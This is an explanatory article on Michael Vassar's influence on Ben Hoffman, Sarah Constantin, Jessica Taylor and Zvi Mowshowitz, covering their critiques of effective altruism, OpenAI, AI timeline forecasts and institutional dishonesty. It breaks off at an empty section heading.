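# Michael Vassar's influence on Ben Hoffman, Sarah Constantin, Jessica Taylor and Zvi Mowshowitz

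## Who are Michael Vassar and the four writers linked with him?

Michael Vassar is a futurist and entrepreneur who was president of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) from 2009 to 2012. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the first organisations to work on the danger that advanced AI might pose to humanity. Vassar has published little. His ideas have reached the public through a few interviews, old comments on the website LessWrong and, above all, people who have talked with him. Readers often associate four writers with him: Ben Hoffman, Sarah Constantin, Jessica Taylor and Zvi Mowshowitz.

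All five have been in or around two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism (EA). The rationalist community consists of the writers and readers who gathered around LessWrong, many of whom worry about risks from AI. People in EA try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Both movements have given much attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do, and to AI timelines, which are estimates of when AGI will arrive.

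### Vassar's career and MetaMed

The dates of Vassar's presidency come from the biographical note to Spencer Greenberg's podcast interview *Preference Falsification and Postmodernism* (2021). Around the time of his appointment, Vassar wrote in a comment that SIAI had just hired a president from a branch of the film industry, evidently meaning himself. After leaving SIAI, he worked in business consulting, much of it connected with new science, and by 2021 he was mainly investing his own money.

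His best-documented venture from those years is MetaMed, a company that clients could pay to have a team of researchers investigate their individual medical cases. Vassar formally started it in August 2012 with $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, according to HealthWorks Collective's *If a doctor’s opinion isn’t enough, MetaMed will sell you a team*, a report that MedCity News (2013) ran first. The team then had about twenty people, and Vassar expected to take on more minor medical questions in about three years. MetaMed's *Our scientists, doctors & researchers* (2013) lists Mowshowitz as chief executive, Vassar as chief science officer and Constantin among the researchers.

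MetaMed did badly, and Mowshowitz later wrote about why. Its founders had assumed that anyone who believed the company could find life-saving information would pay at least a small fraction of what that information was worth to them. Well over a hundred people told the company they believed it could, but most of them bought nothing. Most of those who did buy chose a project too small for their problem and haggled to make it even smaller.

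MetaMed's team took more than a year and over forty cases to realise that clients were judging its reports by whether they looked expensive. One client showed the staff the kind of report the client had hoped for, a colourful, nicely formatted packet that was out of date and lacked the information the client needed. MetaMed then put more effort into layout and grey-haired doctors with good credentials, so that clients would accept its research.

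Mowshowitz drew from this a general distinction between a thing and its symbolic representation. He reports that Vassar suspected the symbol had displaced the product across giant sections of the economy. MetaMed's sales are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The only account of them comes from the seller, and Mowshowitz concedes that most people who heard the pitch never believed MetaMed had the information. Some of those who said they believed it may have been polite, and their refusal to pay would look the same in the company's figures as a refusal by someone who did believe it.

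### The four writers

Mowshowitz was a champion of the card game Magic: The Gathering before he joined MetaMed. He now writes long and frequent commentaries on AI. His work most relevant to Vassar is Immoral Mazes, a series of essays on organisations whose managers get ahead through internal politics. Constantin, his colleague at MetaMed, has written essays on honesty and criticism within effective altruism.

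Taylor was a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, according to her *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), so she arrived some three years after Vassar's presidency ended. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI.) She had finished a master's degree in computer science at Stanford and turned down a better-paid machine learning job at Google because she thought AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, mattered more for the future. She counts logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, among her best work at MIRI. She says she was collaborating with Vassar around that time, when he was commenting on how various people reasoned and planned, including the leaders of MIRI and CFAR. She later wrote about AI forecasting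 and the politics of AI timelines.

Hoffman is an essayist who posts on his own blog and, as Benquo, on LessWrong. Taylor describes his posts criticising effective altruism (EA), the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy as part of a discussion, during her years at MIRI, about possible corruption in EA and rationalist institutions. His series on GiveWell is long and, he admits, dull. He explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was trying to answer nearly every defence a reader might raise. More recently he has written about how people fight through argument, in posts such as *Discursive Warfare and Faction Formation* and *Predation as Payment for Criticism*, both from January 2025.

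### Vassar's views in his own words

In Big Think's *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar* (2015), Vassar said that if someone invents greater-than-human AGI without taking enough care, humanity is "all but certain" to die out very soon afterwards. The headline omits his condition about caution. He was describing what he expected by default, without major surprises or a long, concerted effort to avoid extinction.

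Six years earlier, as SIAI's president, he had told an interviewer that such an effort should build an AI that wants whatever humans value, rather than build a powerful AI and then restrain it. He reasoned that the builders decide what the system wants, though it would probably have to examine human brains to discover what humans value. He also argued that a single self-improving AI would keep its original goals as it grew more capable, since a change of goals is an accident or a compromise and never an improvement. The first argument depends on builders being able to specify an AI's preferences directly. Developers of current language models shape behaviour through training instead, and cannot be sure what they have instilled.

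Vassar wrote in comments on LessWrong that if the parties to various political quarrels switched to doing what was right, they would all put their efforts into friendly AI (AI with goals that are good for people) and into keeping themselves alive. But his own contingency planning was for economic collapse. He ignored most futuristic disasters because, he wrote, most of them "can't practically be planned for".

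Vassar also discussed prestige in the Big Think interview. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for AI risk famous with the book *Superintelligence*, but Vassar noted that Bostrom had written intelligently about many of the book's ideas as much as twenty years earlier. In the interviewer's paraphrase, scholars took Bostrom seriously only once he directed an institute at Oxford, and the greatest threat to humanity is the lack of any structure that picks up sound ideas quickly. Vassar was quoted directly on a narrower point, saying that risks from biotechnology and the economy are less likely than AI to cause extinction within a few years, but are more immediate and far more complicated. A society that needs two decades to accept a comparatively clear argument will presumably do worse with those risks.

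By 2021 Vassar had a more general account of why people fail to take in what is in front of them. It starts from preference falsification, a term he took from the economist Timur Kuran. People profess beliefs and wishes they do not hold, because honesty would get them into trouble. When power shifts, they change position together and claim to have held the new view all along. Vassar added that the habit damages people's curiosity. They learn to trust their own senses and feelings less, and they avoid looking into how power works, especially how it keeps false beliefs in place.

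He told Greenberg that the practice might be two or three times as common in America now as in the McCarthy era. He based this on a comparison he got from the essayist Paul Graham, in which 84 per cent of Americans in that period said they felt free to speak their minds, against 60 per cent today. His multiple comes from the rise in the share who did not feel free, from 16 to 40 per cent. Vassar called the survey question terrible, and argued only that it was probably terrible in the same way both times. The question also measures reticence, which does not require professing anything false.

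Vassar has discussed conflict in public discourse using a distinction drawn by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers. A mistake theorist sees politics as a shared engineering problem, in which people disagree because some of them are wrong and debate can correct them. A conflict theorist sees it as a struggle in which factions try to take resources from one another. Vassar accepted this description when Greenberg put it to him, then argued that Alexander was such an extreme mistake theorist that he had failed to see a conflict he was in.

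The example was *My IRB Nightmare*, Alexander's account of trying to run a study at the hospital where he worked. (An IRB, or institutional review board, must approve research on people.) Staff were using a questionnaire to diagnose bipolar disorder even though the form carried a warning against this. Alexander wanted to study how well it worked, but the approval process stopped him. Greenberg said he would have blamed the obstacles on inefficiency, as Alexander did. Vassar thought there was "somewhat spontaneous large-scale coordination" to stop the study because its results could have exposed serious wrongs against patients. He cited the article's report that the people reviewing the proposal were not licensed to do so.

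Greenberg then asked what the obstructive staff believed they were doing. Vassar answered that most of them try to believe they are keeping Alexander out of trouble. He also thought the people misusing the questionnaire probably did not know they were doing wrong. A conspiracy in Vassar's sense therefore requires only people who share a sense that information is dangerous and act on it, even without an agreed plan. That makes the claim easier to believe but much harder to test, since timid officials and excessive paperwork would have produced the same obstacles.

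Vassar's remarks on justice have a similar difficulty. He distinguished unfair outcomes from procedural injustice, where institutions systematically break their own rules. To believe in an unjust world, he said, is to think "that courts are trying to be unjust", which sounds like a claim about motive. Shortly afterwards he said that intention didn't matter, only the procedures people carry out. The second version is easier to defend, because an outsider can check whether an institution follows its rules without knowing anyone's motives. It also matters to his theory that everyone is born a mistake theorist and moves towards conflict theory by seeing or suffering procedural injustice.

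Vassar gave Google as an example of an organisation that does little of what it appears to exist for. Greenberg mentioned a former employee who thought the company could lose 90 per cent of its engineers without much noticeable effect on output. Vassar called this true beyond reasonable doubt, and was unsure only whether the figure was 90 or 99 per cent. Greenberg suggested that Google's many abandoned projects might just show that new ventures are difficult. Vassar replied that a rough calculation from the company's resources would rule that out, but he did not do one. His most extreme example was the Nazi death camps, which he described as in some sense the normal working of bureaucracy, with everyone determined not to notice what was happening around them.

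Second-hand summaries of Vassar's views are simpler than what he said in the interview. According to one, the manners that elites regard as civilised in schools, workplaces and politics work by obscuring and suppressing information, and people must talk about this to stop it. This fits what he told Greenberg. According to a more hostile summary, he believes that Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should not attribute to malice what stupidity can explain, is almost always false. His comments on the hospital suggest a view in between, that people avoid knowing what they are doing and so are neither malicious nor merely stupid.

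### What "Vassarite" refers to

"Vassarite" is an informal label, used mostly by people other than those it describes. In a comment on Taylor's essay, Scott Alexander placed her in a group centred on Vassar, "informally dubbed 'the Vassarites'", but said he did not know whether she still belonged to it. The phrase puzzled some LessWrong readers, who had thought Vassar just had a circle of friends.

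One participant in the discussion answered that it was more than that, describing a social scene whose members share concepts, terminology and an outlook but disagree about particular ideas. The participant compared it to the AI safety community or the startup scene, though much smaller. No formal institution governs it, and Vassar has no authority in it beyond his reputation and his ability to persuade. Someone who identified as a member endorsed this description. Another person who knew Vassar well had never come across a formal group either, and said he played an important role in connecting people with one another.

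According to the same participant, the closest thing to an institution is the Median Group, a project put together by friends with similar outlooks. The participant had heard or read roughly two-thirds of its listed members describe Vassar as a strong influence, and did not know the other members. The group does not claim to speak for the wider scene.

The label is loose and has no membership list. Mowshowitz and Constantin worked with Vassar at a company, and Taylor collaborated with him while doing research elsewhere. Either kind of contact could lead a person to adopt his vocabulary, his conclusions, or neither.

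## What did they criticise in effective altruism, OpenAI and AI forecasts?

Between 2017 and 2019, Constantin, Hoffman and Taylor each argued that organisations close to them were giving people a distorted picture of the world. Constantin wrote about honesty in EA, Hoffman about charity evaluation and OpenAI, and Taylor about predictions of AGI. Most of Mowshowitz's criticism of OpenAI came later.

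### Constantin on honesty in effective altruism

In January 2017 Constantin published the essay *EA Has A Lying Problem*. Her evidence was mostly comments by people in the movement on forums and Facebook. Some were about the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities until retirement. Alyssa Vance had written a post questioning who should take it. Ben Todd, chief executive of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that such topics take a long time to write up well, and that doing so does little for growth or fundraising. He suggested that critics run their posts past the organisation concerned before publishing. Constantin took him to mean that EA organisations did not want to answer criticism and would prefer that nobody made it in public.

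Robert Wiblin, also of 80,000 Hours, had said he would simply un-take the pledge if he stopped believing it was the best choice. He compared it to marriage, which people promise for life and sometimes leave, and suggested that autistic people may read promises as more binding than others do. Constantin thought Wiblin was being casual about promises and treating a moral objection as a medical symptom. Her point about promises holds despite the comparison with marriage, because someone who thinks the chance of wanting to quit is no reason to hesitate before pledging cannot regard the pledge as much of a commitment. William MacAskill, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), later said that a serious promise gives a very significant but not overriding reason to keep it, and said he would clarify the pledge.

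Constantin's other main example was Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends animal charities. Hoffman reported in *Between honesty and perjury* (2017) that ACE's page on leafleting described the evidence as "among the strongest bodies of evidence bearing on animal advocacy methods". Elsewhere ACE admitted that this evidence was extremely weak. Both statements can be true if the evidence for every method is poor, but a reader who saw only the first would probably conclude that leafleting had good support. According to Hoffman, no experimental evidence supported leafleting and some counted against it.

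Constantin inferred from these cases that the movement as a whole did not value honesty enough. She retracted part of this in a follow-up post, writing that none of the statements she had quoted were lies and that she should have said "dishonesty" instead. She also admitted putting words in Todd's mouth. Todd had replied that memorable but unfounded criticism had destroyed organisations, and that he wanted critics to consult an organisation to check their facts, not to ask permission. Constantin accepted that he was not against criticism, but still thought bloggers should be free to discuss public statements without clearing their posts first. She stood by her reading of Wiblin.

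She also kept her broader worry, partly because of how some readers had responded. Holly Elmore, a member of the EA community, asked what would follow if persuading "easy marks" to donate saved more lives than persuading fewer people more respectfully. Constantin answered that people who exaggerate a cause's merits will attract others who exaggerate them further, so errors grow as in a financial bubble, whereas open criticism would stop bad ideas early. This argument gives even a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on overall welfare, a reason to be honest when a deception looks useful.

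Her evidence that the problem was widespread is weaker. She had picked quotations that struck her and a few friends as unusually bad. She defended this by saying that a few racist remarks from members of a presidential administration would be enough reason to suspect a wider problem there. But an administration chooses its members and answers for them, while almost anyone could post on an EA forum. Todd and Wiblin held positions in a leading organisation, so their comments count for more, but she had misread Todd's comment more than any other.

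A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that EA was more honest than virtually any other group. The commenter said that people, often from inside the movement, had challenged all of Constantin's examples at the time, and that organisations that made mistakes tended to admit them and change. ACE's response to criticism of its leafleting page partly supports this, but critics had been complaining about the page since at least 2015. In a comment on Raemon's *Building Cooperative Epistemology* (2017), ACE's representative denied any intent to deceive, but announced a longer disclaimer on the page, new entries on ACE's list of mistakes and the removal of a calculator that turned donations into estimates of animals spared.

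Self-correction also depends on people being willing to complain. In the same discussion, one strong supporter of EA said they would probably keep several of their criticisms private because of the social consequences. Another participant replied that the same was true of at least a dozen people. Raemon, who largely agreed with Constantin's main points, thought her title made matters worse by rewarding outrage.

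Hoffman made a more careful case against Todd's suggestion. He argued that one-sided advocates in a court can still lead a judge to the truth because each can answer the other under the same rules. If critics must consult an organisation before publishing but supporters need not, he said, readers lose that protection and must rely on the organisation to volunteer evidence against itself. Hoffman called this a tax on criticism. He did not accuse Todd of bad faith, and he said he usually contacted people himself before writing about them. The forum commenter replied that bad criticism does more damage on average than bad praise, which would justify treating them differently. Neither of them measured the damage, and the leafleting page shows that undeserved praise can also misdirect donors.

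### Why Hoffman thought the movement vouched for itself

In *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017), Hoffman compared EA to a three-year-old who covers her own behaviour chart with stickers and expects her parents to be proud of the total. He thought EA organisations were treating people's trust as an achievement, then using it to ask for more trust.

Hoffman's main example was GiveWell, where he had worked. GiveWell used randomised trials to predict what charities would achieve, and checked that they carried out the work. But it tracked its own impact by website visits and the money donors gave on its recommendation. As far as he could tell, it had never checked whether the predicted benefits followed. It had once estimated that VillageReach, a charity working on immunisation logistics in Mozambique, could save a life for $1,000, and its recommendation brought the charity over $2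 million. GiveWell later found reasons to doubt its original conclusion, but continued to count the money on its impact page without mentioning this.

GiveWell also decided not to track malaria case data from areas where the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) distributed bed nets, because AMF considered the data too poor to show trends. Hoffman objected that this left nobody checking whether the nets reduced malaria there. Unlike the child with the stickers, GiveWell still had outside evidence from the trials, but it had no check that the trial results held in the places it was funding. Hoffman acknowledged that GiveWell did unusually well for a large funder.

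Hoffman thought the problem grew as the work became more speculative. GiveWell's research into other causes became Open Philanthropy, which advised a multi-billion-dollar foundation called Good Ventures and designed new programmes as well as choosing among existing ones. CEA then launched four funds to which donors could delegate their giving, all run by staff of GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. For a time, Giving What We Can recommended these funds as the highest-impact option for donors. One reader objected that a funder that moves to projects with higher expected value is right to think it has become more effective. That is true only if the estimates of expected value are sound, and Hoffman complained that nobody independent was testing them.

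### The arithmetic of preventable deaths

In 2019 Hoffman used a rough calculation to argue that donors could not be facing a large supply of lives to save at the prices charities advertised. He took the roughly 10 million deaths a year from communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases, and assumed that $5,000 would prevent each one:

10,000,000 deaths × $5,000 = $50 billion a year.

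The Gates Foundation's endowment was then about that size, so the foundation could have paid for roughly one year. Hoffman thought even one year would have lasting effects, because many of these deaths come from infections, and fewer infections now would mean fewer later.

He did the same for malaria, which killed about 619,800 people a year according to his source. Preventing all of those deaths at $5,000 each would cost $3.1 billion. Hoffman mistakenly gave $3 billion as the cost of preventing half of them, which would actually cost about $1.5 billion. The correct figure helps his case. Gates could have paid it for decades, and a fall that large should have been easy to see even in noisy data.

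Hoffman concluded that either the big foundations were hoarding money while millions of people died, or the opportunities to save lives cheaply were much rarer than donors had heard. GiveWell had advised Good Ventures not to fully fund its top charities, and he took this as a sign that GiveWell did not act on its own numbers. He told donors to treat such numbers as marketing copy.

GiveWell now estimates that saving a life costs between $3,000 and $8,000 in countries where it supports AMF's net campaigns. At those prices Hoffman's total would be between $30 billion and $80 billion, so his argument depends less on the exact figure than on whether the price would hold as spending grew.

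His critics said it would not. GiveWell's figure is a marginal cost, the cost of saving one more life. Funders reach the easiest cases first, and later ones cost more. One critic gave the example of polio. Funders had spent an estimated $20 billion on it over 37 years, and another $7 billion was budgeted for 2022 to 2029, although the disease was almost gone. If costs rise like that, a foundation can believe the $5,000 figure and still be unable to prevent every death at that price. It may also be sensible for the foundation to save money for better opportunities. Another reply was that a charity with many donors is more independent than one that relies on Good Ventures.

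Hoffman had called a constant price the most generous assumption for people who claim there is a funding gap, by which he meant the amount that charities could spend at close to the advertised price. If costs rise quickly, less money can be spent at that price and the gap is smaller. The critic who had raised polio initially thought Hoffman had this backwards, but withdrew the objection after talking to him. Costs do not always rise, however. Another commenter said that PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS, became much more effective per dose after a large expansion, possibly because wider treatment reduced transmission.

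The calculation therefore counts against the idea that a practically unlimited number of lives can be saved at a fixed low price. It does not show that the next $5,000 given to AMF would fail to save a life, or that GiveWell disbelieved its own estimate.

### OpenAI and the race to build AGI

Hoffman's most consequential example of misplaced trust also involved Open Philanthropy. In 2017 it granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said publicly that it expected the main benefit to come from influence over safety and governance.

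OpenAI's founders set it up partly because they feared what advanced AI might do. Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that founding it made the danger worse. He assumed that giving an AI the right goals is harder than making it powerful, so a team in a hurry is more likely to neglect safety. He worried most about a fast takeoff, in which AI passes some threshold and improves itself faster than people can correct it. The builders would then have only one chance to get its goals right.

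In Hoffman's account, the London laboratory DeepMind had a big enough lead before OpenAI to stop and check its work. Once there is a credible rival, each team trusts itself more than the other and may skip precautions to stop the other from releasing something dangerous first. When one team sees its competitor hurrying, it has more reason to hurry too. This can happen even if everyone involved sincerely wants to prevent a disaster. OpenAI also planned to publish its research, which would help other developers catch up, including some who cared less about safety.

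Hoffman thought it more likely that neither laboratory's work was leading towards superintelligence. In that case, publishing the work would benefit the world, but presenting it as safety work would draw money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that studied the long-term problem directly.

Hoffman therefore argued that OpenAI did not need the grant money and that Open Philanthropy was buying control based on a record that nobody had properly checked. Open Philanthropy had also said it was wary of becoming a dominant funder, because its guidance might distort an organisation's work. Hoffman asked why Karnofsky's judgement should be good enough to steer OpenAI but not other grantees, and why Open Philanthropy had not bought a board seat for someone like Nick Bostrom. He acknowledged that Karnofsky might improve matters slightly and that insiders might know things he did not.

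Defenders of OpenAI could point to the safety researchers it employed, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, whose work Hoffman praised. One commenter who had worked in machine learning said that current models were nowhere near improving themselves, and that developers would probably take more care as the danger got closer. OpenAI has argued that safety must come partly from experience. If a company releases weaker systems first, it can learn from their failures and avoid having only one chance with a very powerful one. MIRI replied, in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, that scientists can test theories about future risks against existing evidence without building ever more capable systems. Gradual release addresses Hoffman's fast-takeoff scenario only if weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones and competition leaves time to act on the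 lessons.

Later events fit parts of Hoffman's argument. He had thought OpenAI's work was unlikely to be directly relevant to building more general AI, but it was, so his warning about a race was the one that applied. By 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were competing closely to build the strongest models. OpenAI had helped to produce one of these competitors, since Amodei left it and co-founded Anthropic. Hoffman had expected OpenAI to produce close competitors mainly through its publications, but it came to withhold the technical details of its strongest models.

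Hoffman's argument is strongest as a claim that OpenAI made the race start sooner. It does not show that the world would have been safer without OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and other companies had the money to develop it. DeepMind would have kept its lead only if all of them had moved slowly.

The value of a board seat is easier to judge. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In late 2023 the directors removed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then reinstated him five days later under pressure from employees and investors (Fortune, 2025). Even the full board could not uphold its most important decision, whatever influence Open Philanthropy had bought. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on the safety of future superintelligent systems, left in 2024, and Fortune described a wider exodus of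 safety researchers.

In June 2025, Mowshowitz urged his readers to look at the OpenAI Files, a collection of documented concerns about the company's governance, leadership and culture that two watchdog groups had just published. He thought even people who had followed the story closely would find some surprises. Critics assembled the collection, so it is a poor guide to how OpenAI usually behaves. Together with the departures, it is better evidence that the company's safety commitments came under strain than that OpenAI's existence made a catastrophe more likely.

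### Taylor on AI timelines

In July 2019 Taylor called short AI timelines a scam. She began with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that revealing them would help others build it sooner. A colleague called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it.

Taylor thought money pushed estimates in the same direction, because a project that promises AGI soon sounds more valuable than one that promises it in a century. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain by 2019, and his Human Brain Project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. Fear of rivals can have the same effect. In 1982 Japan started an ambitious programme to build intelligent computers. Alarm about it helped win funding for similar American research, though the programme fell far short of its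 goals. Taylor heard similar fears in private conversations about AI risk, where people said that "we" must build AGI first because DeepMind or China would not make it safe.

Taylor also argued that the field discouraged sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1965 that the AI techniques of the time could not produce general intelligence, recalled that colleagues at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. When the researcher Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, prominent researchers complained that he offered no alternative. Taylor replied that a criticism can be correct without one, and that if critics of one route to AGI must always propose another, the public will keep hearing that some route is about to work.

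Taylor said she was not denying that deep learning was a major advance or that narrow AI could transform the world within twenty years. She was not certain that AGI would take longer than that, and she allowed that some researchers might have private evidence, though she thought this unlikely. She also did not accuse most people of consciously lying. She thought many were sincerely confused, and she attributed most of the distortion to motivated reasoning, which people hide even from themselves.

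Scott Alexander objected that there were biases in both directions. People who expected AGI soon also told him that they could not say so publicly, because others would dismiss them as alarmists. He thought each side in a dispute tends to feel silenced. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. He also disliked calling honest but biased reasoning a "scam".

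Alexander's objection weakens Taylor's conclusion that the overall distortion favoured short timelines. Her historical cases show that funding and fear can produce inflated forecasts, but she chose projects that had failed. To find the net direction of the bias, one would also need to count the forecasts that were too cautious. A reader who later nominated the essay for LessWrong's annual review thought it did not support its hypothesis very well but found it useful to engage with.

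AI progress since 2019 cannot settle whether those pressures existed, because people can reach a correct forecast for bad reasons. But it should change how outsiders see the secrecy. In 2019 they had almost no way to check a claim to have undisclosed evidence, but developers have since released systems that anyone can test. What those systems can do is evidence about AGI, regardless of how honest or biased the earlier forecasters were.

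Taylor's technical opinion has fared much worse. She said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI soon had merit, and that she had little to add to what Marcus had said. Marcus had written in 2012 that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inferences and would probably struggle with abstract ideas. By December 2026, AI systems built on deep learning had proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In Marcus's favour, these systems also use other tools, such as programs that check proofs, and he had predicted that deep learning would be one part of a larger whole. But the neural networks supply most of the reasoning he doubted they could do. The twenty years in Taylor's example run until 2039, and people already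 had better technical grounds for expecting AGI within that period than she recognised.

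## Why do they think institutions stop being honest?

Taylor attributed most of the distortion she saw in AI forecasting to reasoning that people hide even from themselves. Hoffman and Mowshowitz tried to explain how institutions come to depend on that kind of self-deception. Hoffman wrote about language and shame, and Mowshowitz about what gets managers promoted.

### Words that both describe and accuse

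American defendants who accept a plea bargain are expected to affirm under oath that nobody used threats or promises to get them to plead guilty, though the bargain itself usually offers a lighter punishment than they would risk at trial. In *Can crimes be discussed literally?*, Hoffman concluded that American lawyers routinely advise clients to lie under oath, and that the courts rely heavily on this. He expected most people to hear this as a hysterical conspiracy theory. If he explained the details, they might concede it was true but would object to words like "lie" and "fraud" because everyone does it.

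Hospitals were his other main example. Staff certify that they gave medicines and tests on a schedule that nurses with so many patients could not have kept. The system would temporarily stop if everyone refused to sign, and one person refusing alone might only make things worse.

Hoffman thought such cases were hard to discuss because people use "lie" both to describe a false statement meant to deceive and to call for punishing whoever made it. When a falsehood becomes normal, few people want to punish everyone involved, so people stop using the word, even as a description. Someone trying to interpret medical statistics then has no short, neutral term for a tendency to produce false records.

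Some readers replied that Hoffman's own examples were accusations. He had called "the American hospital system is built on lies" a straightforward summary. One critic pointed out that hospitals would also stop working if nobody took out the rubbish, but nobody would say they are built on rubbish disposal. Hoffman answered that he would not use the phrase as a complete summary without context, but that people would seize on it even where the context made his meaning clear. The critic is right that the phrase exaggerates how central the false records are. But Hoffman's argument does not depend on it, because many people would still hear the much plainer "staff falsify records" as an attack.

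Another commenter, Jonathan Monroe, argued that the plea statement is closer to a white lie, since the judge knows the defendant is under pressure and nobody is fooled. Hoffman asked why the court would want the statement if it deceived no one. Monroe guessed that it gave locally elected prosecutors and judges plausible deniability when federal judges reviewed their work. Hoffman replied that deniability requires some deception, and that hundreds of millions of Americans know far less than the judge about how the courts work. His reply is a good answer to the claim that nobody is misled, but it doesn't show that the statement's purpose is to mislead the public, because a sworn statement can also make a plea harder to challenge later, whether or not anyone believes it.

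Ben Pace writes in his review of Hoffman's *Can crimes be discussed literally?* that he at first thought the essay was probably wrong and confused, but changed his mind after noticing how often people asked him not to talk about what some person or group had done. Another reviewer thought Hoffman's wish for neutral language was hopeless. The reviewer argued that people hate lying, so any new word for it will soon sound just as harsh, and that if it didn't, people would have less reason to avoid lying.

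### How shame becomes a coalition

In *Guilt, Shame, and Depravity*, Hoffman also tried to explain why people protect one another from this kind of scrutiny. He used "guilt" for the state of people who have broken a community's trust and intend to repair it by owning up. Shame begins when they decide to hide what they did. Keeping a public story separate from a private one is tiring, so they often arrange to forget the private one. As a mild example, Hoffman wrote that he sometimes had a fully conscientious work persona with no awareness of his reasons for staying up late on the internet. If anyone had asked about the late nights, he would have felt tense and found it hard to think, without consciously intending to mislead.

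He calls the next stage "depravity". People who want to avoid investigation help to derail investigations of others and expect the same help in return. They don't need to meet in secret, because they recognise one another by how they react when someone starts asking questions. If the pressure to find a culprit is too strong, they direct it at someone outside the coalition who is ashamed and might even confess. Hoffman suggested that when a newcomer to finance asks whether a practice is illegal, colleagues sometimes identify that person as an outsider who gets no share of the profits.

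According to Hoffman, bad incentives push people into this state, but good incentives do not reliably bring them out, because people in it have stopped examining their incentives honestly. One of his remedies is to give them work in which mistakes have physical consequences and social skill cannot help.

A commenter objected that people who hid Jews from the Nazis also derailed investigations and covered for one another, although they were doing right. Political parties protect their members similarly. Hoffman answered that such groups already know what they have in common and do not need to recognise one another by subtle signs. His answer works for the people hiding Jews, who had a plan, but less well for politicians, who often defend a colleague before anyone has agreed on a position. An outsider who sees people protect one another cannot easily tell whether they are acting from shared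 shame or ordinary loyalty. This is also a problem for Vassar's account of the hospital staff who blocked Alexander's study.

A reader on LessWrong thought both essays said little more than that people are sometimes hypocritical. Another reader replied that the essays make more specific claims, namely that people stop applying words like "lie" to normal falsehoods, that shame can make people forget their own motives, and that ashamed people band together to hide information in general. These claims do go beyond ordinary hypocrisy, but they also need more evidence, and Hoffman mostly offers examples.

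Monroe had expressed his objection in terms of simulacra levels, a four-step scale adapted from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. Suppose a manager says that a project is on schedule. At level one, the manager says so because it is true. At level two, the manager says so to make the boss believe it, whether or not it is true. At level three, the manager says so to show that they are on the team, and the boss understands it that way. At level four, the manager says whatever will be useful, regardless of the facts or any settled loyalty. Monroe put the plea statement at level three. Hoffman published a discussion of the scale, and Taylor wrote about a similar drift in a July 2019 parable about a gullible king, which one of Hoffman's readers understood as a story about optimism working like a conspiracy to hide information. Hoffman listed an essay by Taylor as related reading for his account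 of depravity. Mowshowitz recommended Hoffman's discussion as the best reference he had seen, and wrote that simulacra levels were continuing to rise. But in his *Mazes Sequence Roundup* (2020), Mowshowitz acknowledged that his understanding of the levels differed from Hoffman's in important ways, and suggested that the levels might be a better central concept than mazes. In Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), he explained both ideas to Greenberg's podcast audience.

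### What gets managers promoted in an immoral maze

Mowshowitz based his theory in *Immoral Mazes* on *Moral Mazes*, a 1988 book by the sociologist Robert Jackall about managers in large American companies. LessWrong's *Moral Mazes* index dates his essays from December 2019 to February 2020. Mowshowitz changed "moral" to "immoral" because he thought Jackall's title suggested a place where it is hard to work out what is right. He thinks people in these organisations oppose morality and come to treat immorality as a virtue.

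The theory starts with how hard it is to judge middle managers. Sales and new products depend on many people and on the market, so they are hard to trace to one manager. Successful managers may also have moved to another post before their mistakes become apparent. Their superiors, who are mostly managers too, therefore have to judge them by something other than results.

Jackall's managers believed that above a certain rank everyone was about equally able, and that economic results depended mostly on things outside their control. One told him, "Personality spells success or failure, not what you do on the field." Another said people in authority will always pick their own candidate, because they see the others as less competent. If ability is equal and results are luck, the remaining differences between managers are loyalty, political skill and visible effort.

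Too many qualified managers are competing for too few positions, so anyone who holds something back is likely to lose to someone who does not. Jackall found that higher-level managers commonly spent twelve to fourteen hours a day at the office. Mowshowitz argues that the pressure also shapes their friendships, hobbies, politics, choice of home and finally their morals. Most still fail to get ahead, because their rivals have made the same sacrifices. He says mazes destroy "slack", the time and resources that people do not need in order to win.

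Honesty suffers because accurate information threatens this arrangement. A clear record of who decided what lets people assign blame, and a manager who points to real results implies that some colleagues have none. Mowshowitz thinks managers destroy information and records, which makes performance even harder to measure and politics even more important. When he asked readers to define maze behaviour, one suggested playing company politics, especially punishing people who try to communicate clearly about ethics and results. Mowshowitz called this a central case but thought the full pattern was broader.

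Mowshowitz calls the managers' belief that they are all equally able "completely bonkers", but his theory requires only that they believe it. One reader asked why managers who are good at their jobs would not push for better measurement, so that others would notice their ability. Mowshowitz would presumably answer that people who have adapted to the maze promote others like themselves. This could explain how a maze lasts, but it does less to explain how political managers first come to dominate.

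### Why extra layers make it worse

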